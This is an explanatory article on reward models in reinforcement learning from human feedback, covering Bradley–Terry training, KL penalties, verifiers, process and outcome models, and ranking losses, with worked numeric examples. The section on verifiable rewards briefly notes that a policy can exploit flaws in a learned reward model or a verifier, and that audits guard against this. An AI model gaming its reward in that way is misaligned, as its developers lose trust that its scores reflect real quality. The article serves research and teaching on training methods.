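# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: contrastive training and rejection sampling

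## From human comparisons to a trained language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers train the network on choices people have made between pairs of responses, and use its scores to improve a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became famous with ChatGPT, which was trained with this method, according to its launch announcement. For a while in 2023, people used "post-training", the work done after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to mean mostly RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) now treats it as one of several stages of post-training.

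### Responses as probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, the two-token response has probability 0.3. Long responses have very small probabilities. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of less than one in a billion. Calculations therefore usually use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

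In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A language model is a policy when viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The prompt is the situation and the entire response is the action.

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good answers, written by people or a stronger model, and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. For example, when given "What is the capital of France?", a model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common on the web. After supervised fine-tuning, it answers "Paris".

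Imitation has limits, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it pushes the model to copy weak demonstrations as well as strong ones. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct wording to imitate.

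Human comparisons are useful because quality is often hard to express as a formula. In summarisation, researchers had ROUGE, which measures how far a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. Stiennon's team considered it a rough proxy for quality, and their human judges preferred summaries from a model optimised against learned preferences to summaries from one optimised for ROUGE. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but a person can look at two attempts and say which went better.

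### One prompt through the pipeline

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The fine-tuned model produces two responses. The first suggests a polite acknowledgement with a reason and a new date, and includes a draft. The second advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A labeller, the person hired to compare responses, picks the first. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt and the two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

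The label is relative, so the chosen response may be wrong as long as it is better than the alternative, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. The label also comes without an explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), reproduces a real pair of answers to the question of who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that office-holders change. The person chose the second answer, but the record does not show whether the correct name or the careful tone decided it, and separating the two influences requires many pairs.

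Developers train the reward model on these pairs. They usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The training loss is contrastive, meaning that it depends on how one response scores relative to another. A statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that one response is chosen over the other.

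Training can now continue without new human comparisons. Developers take fresh prompts, sample responses from the policy, score them with the reward model and update the policy with a policy-gradient method, which makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The policy comes to favour the courteous email and, if the reward model has learned something general, to show some tact on questions for which labellers compared no responses. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

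The true reward is what people actually want from a response, but nobody observes it directly. Training therefore uses a proxy reward, the reward model's score. The two differ partly because the comparisons are finite and noisy, and partly because particular people made them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their procedure fitted a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. Those labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

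### Distance from the starting point

Because the proxy is imperfect, a policy free to chase it can drift into odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from a reference policy, a fixed copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, in most cases straight after supervised fine-tuning. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

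KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y to the prompt x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the polite and blunt responses are the only possible answers to the student's question, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If training moves the policy to 90% polite and 10% blunt, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.51. The divergence is also larger when training makes a behaviour common that the reference policy rarely shows. If the reference policy had produced the polite response only 1% of the time, moving to 90% would have given a divergence of about 3.8 nats, roughly ten times as much.

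Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a number the developers set. If the polite response earns a reward of 1 and the blunt one 0, three candidate policies compare as follows.

| Polite : blunt | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) | Net at β = 1 | Net at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
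| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

The last step towards certainty adds more reward than penalty only when the lighter penalty is used. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

### What developers do with a score

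In reinforcement learning, the score of each sampled response determines how the policy's parameters change. In best-of-N selection, the system samples several responses to a prompt and returns the highest-scoring one without changing the model. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many responses, keep the high-scoring ones and train the model to imitate them, just as they would with human-written responses. Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs with a contrastive loss.

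Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is hard to classify among these methods. Its training step is imitation, but the model imitates its own responses, selected by reward, so high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable, as it does under a policy gradient. Lambert calls it the most basic RLHF technique and lists policy gradients separately as the reinforcement learning algorithms. Lambert also observes that policy-gradient methods keep performing better in practice, although they are much harder to run. That advantage needs explaining if the two approaches are fundamentally the same, and if they differ, it should be possible to say what imitation leaves out.

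### Origins

The statistics are much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire if they must judge many samples at once. One of the original examples compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge preferred it in seven. The diets looked nearly equal when the results were pooled, because the judges' disagreement cancelled out. Bradley also acknowledged that Ernst Zermelo had reached the same formula in 1929 while working on chess tournaments.

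Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Their agents played Atari games or moved simulated robots, while people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. A reward model trained on the comparisons scored the agents' behavior instead, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which no one had a workable reward formula.

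Work on text followed in 2019, with mixed results, because the labellers' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers'. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained and monitored their labellers closely, and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of their advantage over supervised models at the larger size they tested.

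In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT, which extended the method from one task to the range of prompts that customers wrote. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The trained models still made up facts and accepted questions with false premises, but this three-step sequence became standard.

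### Rewards from a program

Some responses can be scored without human judgment. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with it and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training on the output of such a program, called a verifier, is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The verifier replaces the reward model in the pipeline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, recommends making tasks verifiable whenever possible. It argues that a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is unaffected by flattery, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit.

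By 2026, verifiers cover much more than school mathematics and software tests. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Each training task includes a verifier program that inspects the state of the machine and must return 0 at the start and 1 on a reference example of the finished job. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the reward comes from software that checks proofs of a program's correctness. Training on this reward raised the success rate on held-out problems from the DafnyBench benchmark from 66.1% to 93.5%. A verifier can also reward something its author did not intend, so both projects include safeguards. The first tests whether each verifier captures the task's instruction, and the second has an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier.

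Some reward methods are hybrids that fall between the exact-match program and the preference-trained network. Simple matching rules become unreliable when the answer is a complicated mathematical expression, so *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether the response and the reference agree. Rubrics can handle more open-ended work. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single number, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

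Learned reward models still work better than verifiers for open-ended conversation. The clearest evidence comes from *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same four-billion-parameter model with one algorithm and varied only the prompts and the reward. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the untrained model scored 71.6%. Training on mathematics prompts with a verifier raised the score to 79.8%, and training on chat prompts with a reward model, which had no access to correct answers, raised it to 79.2%. On a conversation benchmark, the mathematics run scored 29.9% and the chat run 61.2%. Part of this gap comes from the prompts, since the reward model raised conversation scores only a little when the prompts were all mathematics. The verifier run did slightly better on the hardest competition problems. These are small models, and another language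 model judged the conversations, but Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry across the model sizes and reward models they tried.

Developers of large models therefore use both. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, with reinforcement learning against verifiers. It then used rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiers with reward models. According to Lambert, the developers of several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, instead train nine or more specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then teach a single model to match the specialists on responses that it generates itself.

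## How a reward model learns a score from comparisons

### A language model with a different last layer

The new last layer that turns a language model into a reward model is very simple. A language model represents each token of its input as a hidden state, a long list of numbers that successive layers revise in light of the tokens before it. The usual last layer turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a linear head in its place, which outputs a single number:

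r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state at the last token, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head adds only 4,097 parameters to a network that may have billions. Training normally adjusts the rest of the network too, so the hidden states change until a weighted sum of their entries predicts people's choices well.

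These models process text from left to right, so each hidden state can depend only on the prompt and the words up to that point, and only the last hidden state can reflect the whole response. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives a short implementation that takes the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token. The code has to skip the padding added to shorter responses when the network processes several together.

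The network scores each response separately. During training, the chosen and rejected responses both go through the same network, and their scores are compared only in the loss. After training, the network can therefore score a single response on its own. Ranking sixteen responses takes sixteen passes through the network, whereas a model that needed two responses at a time would take 120 passes to cover every pair. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*), and the larger ones generally perform better on new prompts.

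### From latent strengths to a loss

A labeller's choice has two possible values, while the network outputs a number of any size. The Bradley–Terry model connects them. It assumes that each item i has a latent strength p_i, a positive number that nobody observes directly, and that

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Strengths must be positive but the network's output can be negative, so the next step is to write each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i):

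P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_i) gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5. A gap of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of two points multiplies them by about 7.4. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes the formula as a useful approximation. Real preferences can violate it, for instance when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

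Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For one preference pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and training minimises the average over all pairs. It matters that the logarithm comes before the average. Suppose a model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.99 on one pair and 0.01 on another. Its average probability is 0.50, the same as for a model that guesses 0.50 both times. The joint probabilities are very different, however, at about 0.01 and 0.25. The logarithm makes a confident mistake expensive.

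Some papers write this loss in the equivalent form log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). It is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a two-class classifier. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls reward-model training logistic regression on reward differences.

### What one comparison changes

Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the polite email to the professor a score of 1.2 and the blunt one 0.2. Their strengths are exp(1.2) = 3.32 and exp(0.2) = 1.22, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks the polite email is 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeller picks the polite email and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the labeller picks the blunt one.

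The gradient shows how the parameters respond. Write Δ for the chosen score minus the rejected score. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), and the chain rule then gives

gradient = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected),

where ∇r is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that score fastest. Training steps against the gradient, so it widens the gap between the two scores. The size of the step depends on the weight 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model had given to the choice the labeller did not make. In the email example the weight is 0.269.

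| Gap Δ (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on training. The weight at a gap of 5 is about a fortieth of the weight at a gap of 1. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and climbs towards 1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong order. Roitman compares this to hard-example mining, the practice of concentrating training on difficult cases, but incorrectly places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores. Giving more weight to misordered pairs helps when the label is right, but it also gives a labeller's mistake a strong effect on the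 parameters.

Suppose a very small network has a two-entry hidden state, (2, 2) for the polite email and (0, 1) for the blunt one, and the head's weights are 0.4 and 0.2 with no constant. The scores are then 1.2 and 0.2, as before. For the head, ∇r is the hidden state, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights change by 0.1 × 0.269 × (2, 1), to 0.454 and 0.227. The polite email's score rises to 1.36 and the predicted probability to 0.757. The blunt email's score also rises, from 0.20 to 0.23, even though the labeller rejected it. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores. The head's constant b adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out and never receives an update.

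If many people compare the two emails and a share q picks the polite one, the average loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q. A gap of 1.0, for example, minimizes the loss if 73.1% of them pick the polite email. When a pair has only one label, q = 1 for the chosen response, so the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap widens, and no finite gap minimizes it. Training on other pairs limits the gap, because all pairs share the same parameters and some of the other labels favor a smaller gap. With too many passes over the same data, a large network can fit each label separately and assign high probability to choices that were close to a coin toss.

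The factor ∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected also affects the size of the step, but researchers paid it little attention until recently. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the head's gradient is exactly the weight 1 − σ(Δ) times the distance between the two hidden states. For the rest of the network, they derived an upper bound of the same form under a smoothness assumption. In the two-entry example, the hidden states differ by (2, 1). A pair whose hidden states differed by only (0.2, 0.1) would move the head a tenth as far, even if the model were equally wrong about it.

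The effect is a problem because the responses in hard pairs are often similar. Two programs may differ only in one faulty line, and their hidden states will then be close together. By contrast, a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request differ in almost every word. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same score gap and found that gradients still grew with the distance between hidden states. Among the categories of a standard test set, reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients.

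NormBT divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' hidden states, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall step size stable. In tests on models with two and three billion parameters, it raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by more than 5%. The method relies on good labels, because two responses can also have similar hidden states when neither is clearly better, and NormBT then gives more weight to a label that may be a guess.

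### What a score of 3 means

A response's score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. If one response scores 3 and another scores 2, the model predicts that people will choose the first one 73% of the time. If the other response scores 6 instead, the prediction drops to 5%.

The reason is a short piece of algebra, which Zhao sets out as a proposition. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

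r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish r from r′. Developers sometimes set a zero point by convention, for instance by shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations average zero. This moves every score by the same amount, so the differences between prompts are still arbitrary.

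Suppose two replies to the professor score 3 and 2, while two solutions to a geometry problem score −4 and −5. These scores don't show that the emails are better work, because a reward model that added 7 to every geometry score would fit the comparisons equally well and give both pairs the same scores. A trained network does produce a particular offset for each prompt, but that offset comes from its starting parameters and what it has learned on other prompts, and no labeller has checked it.

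Adding c(x) doesn't change which of several responses to one prompt scores highest, since it shifts all their scores equally. But it can change which responses pass a fixed cutoff across a mixed set of prompts. For example, keeping every response that scores above 2 could discard all the geometry solutions and keep poor emails.

Comparing responses to different prompts could remove most of the ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. If labellers compared enough responses across prompts to link them all together, only one constant, shared by every prompt, would remain undetermined. The paper also argues that such comparisons can improve the labels, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and are easier to rank. That result assumes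 that quality follows bell-shaped distributions. It also assumes that people can judge whether a good email is better than a good proof, which is a less natural question than the usual one of which response better answers the same prompt.

The formula gives a probability only for a pair of responses, but many descriptions treat a single score as a probability of quality. Lambert writes in one passage that reward models output the probability that a text is of high quality, meaning the chosen one in a pair. The logistic function converts a single score of 3 to 0.953, but this is the predicted chance of beating a response to the same prompt that scores 0, and the zero point is arbitrary. Roitman notes that a system that needs a real probability, for example to decide whether an answer is safe to show, requires a further calibration step with other data.

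Even a perfectly predicted preference gives little information about absolute quality, because the labels are only relative. Zhao therefore recommends judging reward models by how accurately they predict new comparisons, how well calibrated those predictions are, and what happens when developers use the scores.

### Outcome, process and value models, and judges

Several other models produce numbers about responses, and some have the same architecture. They differ in what they predict and in the labels they learn from. This table extends a comparison by Lambert.

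| Model | What it predicts | What it learns from | Where the output appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A score whose differences predict people's choices | Preference pairs | Last token |
| Outcome reward model | The probability that the final answer is correct | Single responses marked correct or incorrect | Every token of the response |
| Process reward model | Whether each reasoning step is correct | Labels on individual steps | End of each step |
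| Value function | The average reward the current policy will go on to earn | Rewards of the policy's own responses | Every token of the response |
| Language model as judge | A verdict or rating | Written instructions, sometimes with extra training | Generated text |

A solution to an algebra problem might set up the right equation, make a sign error in the second step, and make another in the third that cancels the first, so that the final answer is correct. An outcome reward model learns that every token belongs to a correct solution, including the two errors. A process reward model learns that the first step is right and the other two are wrong. A preference-trained reward model can learn from the solution only after someone compares it with another one.

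Outcome reward models grew out of work in 2021 on grade-school mathematics problems. The usual loss is −log p for a correct response and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one, where p is the predicted probability of being correct, and training applies it at each token. Each response has its own label, so adding 1 to all the scores would change the predictions and the loss, whereas in a comparison between two responses the added constant would cancel. If an outcome model is well calibrated, a raw score of 3 corresponds, through the logistic function, to a 95% chance that the response is correct. A preference-trained model's score can't be interpreted this way.

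Process reward models usually classify steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, or just as correct or incorrect. A common way to score a whole solution is to multiply the probabilities that its steps are correct, so ten steps at 0.9 each give a score of about 0.35. The labels describe only the step itself, so a true line of algebra counts as correct even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

A value function would reflect that lack of progress. It estimates the average reward the current policy will get if it continues from a given point. If the policy recovers from the first sign error in one attempt out of five, and a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer, the value just after the error is 0.2. Value functions often have the same head as outcome models, but they train on-policy, meaning on responses sampled from the current policy. As the policy improves, the value of the same half-finished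 solution rises, while an outcome model's labels stay fixed. Policy-gradient methods use the value as a baseline to check whether a response turned out better than expected.

Developers can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge. The prompt contains the question, two responses and instructions to choose the better one, often with warnings to ignore the responses' length and order. The judge can explain its choice and apply new criteria without retraining, but it has to generate text for each comparison.

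Lambert reports that language models prompted as judges tend to trail dedicated reward models on tests built for reward models. Results from mid-2025 were more mixed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asked models to find the one good response among four. A reward model with only eight billion parameters scored highest overall, at 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%. But Gemini led by 89.8% to 77.6% on the mathematics questions, presumably because it could work out the answers.

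The hardest model to classify is one trained on pairs in which the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. It uses the same labels as an outcome model, and some papers have called it one. Lambert classes it as a Bradley–Terry reward model because it trains on the pairwise loss and gives one score per response.

Suppose a reward model trained on comparisons gives two solutions scores of 2.0 and 0.5. It then predicts an 82% chance that the first is correct, given that exactly one of them is. It could give these same scores if both solutions were wrong, while an outcome model could give both a low probability of being correct. A problem on which every sampled solution fails provides no pairs to train the reward model, but it provides plenty of examples for an outcome model.

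An outcome model's raw scores can serve as Bradley–Terry scores for pairs in which exactly one solution is correct. Suppose the model gives two solutions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being correct, and treat the two events as independent. Given that exactly one is correct, the odds that it is the first are p₁(1 − p₂) to p₂(1 − p₁). The logarithm of those odds is the difference between the model's two raw scores, as Bradley–Terry requires. A pairwise model's scores cannot be converted into probabilities of correctness, because its c(x) is unknown.

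### Epochs and starting models

Developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, because training on the same labels again can cause the overconfidence described above. The problem gets worse if they treat every pair in a ranking of several responses as a separate example.

The one-epoch rule has exceptions. Malik and colleagues trained many Bradley–Terry reward models with different settings, and eight of the eighteen best ones they list had trained for two epochs. Several models trained for more than one epoch also did well when used to train policies. The number of epochs is therefore worth testing, since one is not a safe default for every dataset. But these models were the best from a search over settings, so the result does not show that a second epoch helps on average.

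Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that training a reward model from a better starting model improved performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. Results on a small set of existing benchmarks could help identify good starting models before any reward-model training.

A language model's abilities seem to carry over to the reward model built on it. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, beat reward models ten times their size on mathematics questions. Earlier post-training also affects the reward model. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 both start from the same pretrained eight-billion-parameter model, but the reward models built on them had different strengths.

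The best starting point also depends on the policy that the reward model will train. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu 3 policy with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Reward models that came from the same lineage as the policy and were trained on similar prompts gave similarly good results, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did much worse, including some with top benchmark scores, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. When reward models were instead used to pick the best of 16 responses, benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). These experiments cover one family of policies, but they support the older practice of starting the reward model from a copy of the policy's own fine-tuned model. They also suggest that developers should copy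 the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model.

### Distributions instead of single scores

A single score cannot show whether people agree that a response is mediocre or disagree about its quality, or whether the response resembles the model's training data. Several projects in 2026 therefore replaced the score with a distribution over possible scores.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gets a probability distribution over ratings from a language model without adding a new head. The model receives the prompt and response in a template that asks for a rating. The method then takes the next-token probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to sum to one. The predicted probability of a preference is the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response.

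Suppose there are only three ratings, and the model gives ratings 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the rejected one. The chosen response wins with a 2 against a 1, or with a 3 against anything lower, so its probability of winning is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. The rejected response wins with probability 0.11, and the remaining 0.26 is the probability of a tie. The loss is −log 0.63, so probability assigned to ties raises the loss, and training pushes the two distributions apart. The method then averages each response's ratings, weighted by probability, to get ordinary scores of 2.5 and 1.7.

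The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the same idea with continuous ratings. If each response's rating is its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the probability that one rating exceeds another is the logistic function of the score difference. The new method lets the distribution of ratings take a different shape for each response, including one with two peaks when labellers disagree.

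Accuracy was only 1.1 to 2.1 points higher across four benchmarks than with a Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Pairwise comparisons alone give little information about where a response belongs on the scale, although the language model has already learned something about what a rating of 8 means. The project therefore added labels of good, normal or bad to its training pairs and trained the model to rate good responses 7 to 9 and bad ones 1 to 3. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. This improvement came from the information the labels added about individual responses, which a change of output format could not provide.

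*RewardUQ* (2026) studies reward models that give upper and lower bounds for each score to reflect uncertainty from limited training data. If the polite email's score lies between 0.7 and 1.7 and the blunt one's between 0.0 and 0.4, the gap could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. The predicted preference for the polite email then ranges from 57% to 85%, whereas using only the midpoints of the two scores would give 73%. Collecting more comparisons can narrow this range, but it would not remove a spread caused by real disagreement among people.

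Most uses of a reward model still require one number per response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) generates a set of scores for each response by refining random noise, then uses their mean for reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. The mean discards the information about uncertainty, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for keeping. It uses the whole distribution to derive an effective reward that is lower where the model is less certain. Developers can use this reward in the ordinary KL-penalised objective.

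## Which comparisons the model is trained on

A reward model can learn only the distinctions that its training pairs contain. Two developers who use the same network and loss will get different reward models if one pairs good answers with gibberish and the other pairs them with plausible mistakes.

### One winner among several candidates

The pairwise loss is the smallest case of a more general one. Suppose a labeller sees K responses to a prompt and picks the best. The softmax function turns the K scores into shares that sum to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the winner's share:

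loss = −log [ exp(r_winner) / Σ exp(r_j) ],

where the sum runs over all K responses. With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the winner scores 2 and the others score 1 and 0, the shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is 0.408. A training step pushes the winner's score up with weight 1 − 0.665 = 0.335, and pushes the other two down with weights 0.245 and 0.090. The upward and downward weights always balance, and the closest rival gets the hardest push.

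The same formula appears in representation learning, where networks learn useful features from unlabelled data. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) called it InfoNCE. In the paper's speech experiments, the network received a stretch of sound and had to pick out the true continuation from a set of N snippets. The other N − 1 snippets, called negatives, were random samples from the data.

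Given a context c, the probability that snippet x_i is the true continuation is proportional to p(x_i|c) times the product of p(x) over all the other snippets x. Dividing by the product of p(x) over the whole set leaves p(x_i|c) / p(x_i). The loss is therefore lowest when each score equals the logarithm of this density ratio, plus a constant. If a sound makes up 10% of continuations in this context but only 1% of sounds overall, the ratio is 10 and the score is log 10, or about 2.3, plus the constant.

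| | InfoNCE | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The true continuation and random samples from the data | Responses to one prompt, usually written by language models |
| Source of the label | The data themselves, which record what came next | A person or a judge model |
| What the score estimates | The logarithm of a density ratio | A utility whose differences predict choices |
| What stays undetermined | One constant per context | One constant per prompt |

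Changing the negatives affects the two kinds of score differently. If the negatives came from a source in which the same sound made up 5% of the total, the ratio would fall to 2 and the score to 0.7. A utility would not change, because if 73% of people prefer the polite email to the blunt one, that share stays the same however often the pair appears in the training data. In theory, the mix of pairs therefore affects only how precisely a reward model learns each gap, but in practice it also affects the scores themselves, because the data are limited and real preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula only roughly.

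InfoNCE leaves a constant undetermined, which is a problem for researchers who want the ratio itself. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) adds an anchor to the loss, which makes the estimated ratio converge to the correct value as the amount of data grows. The better ratio estimate did not improve the features the network learned.

The choice of negatives affected those features. Van den Oord and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the features. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from other recordings of the same speaker, and 57.3% when they came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers. Presumably a network can often reject a different voice without learning much about the sounds.

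### Rankings and strengths of preference

A labeller who ranks all K responses gives more information than one who only names a winner. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response, set it aside, pick the best of the rest, and so on. If r₍ₖ₎ is the score of the response in place k, then

P(ranking) = Π exp(r₍ₖ₎) / [ exp(r₍ₖ₎) + exp(r₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + exp(r₍K₎) ],

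where the product runs from k = 1 to K. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top response wins the first choice with probability 0.665. The next wins against the last with probability 0.731, and the final choice is certain. The expected ranking therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert cites the Starling models, early open models trained with RLHF, as a well-known use of this loss.

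Most developers split a ranking into pairs instead. For the same three scores, the pairwise probabilities are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. Multiplying them gives a similar result, 0.471, but treats the three outcomes as independent. This assigns about 13% of the probability to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce.

This dependence made InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues initially shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each prompt had four to nine ranked responses, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the model could update on the same text eight times in one epoch.

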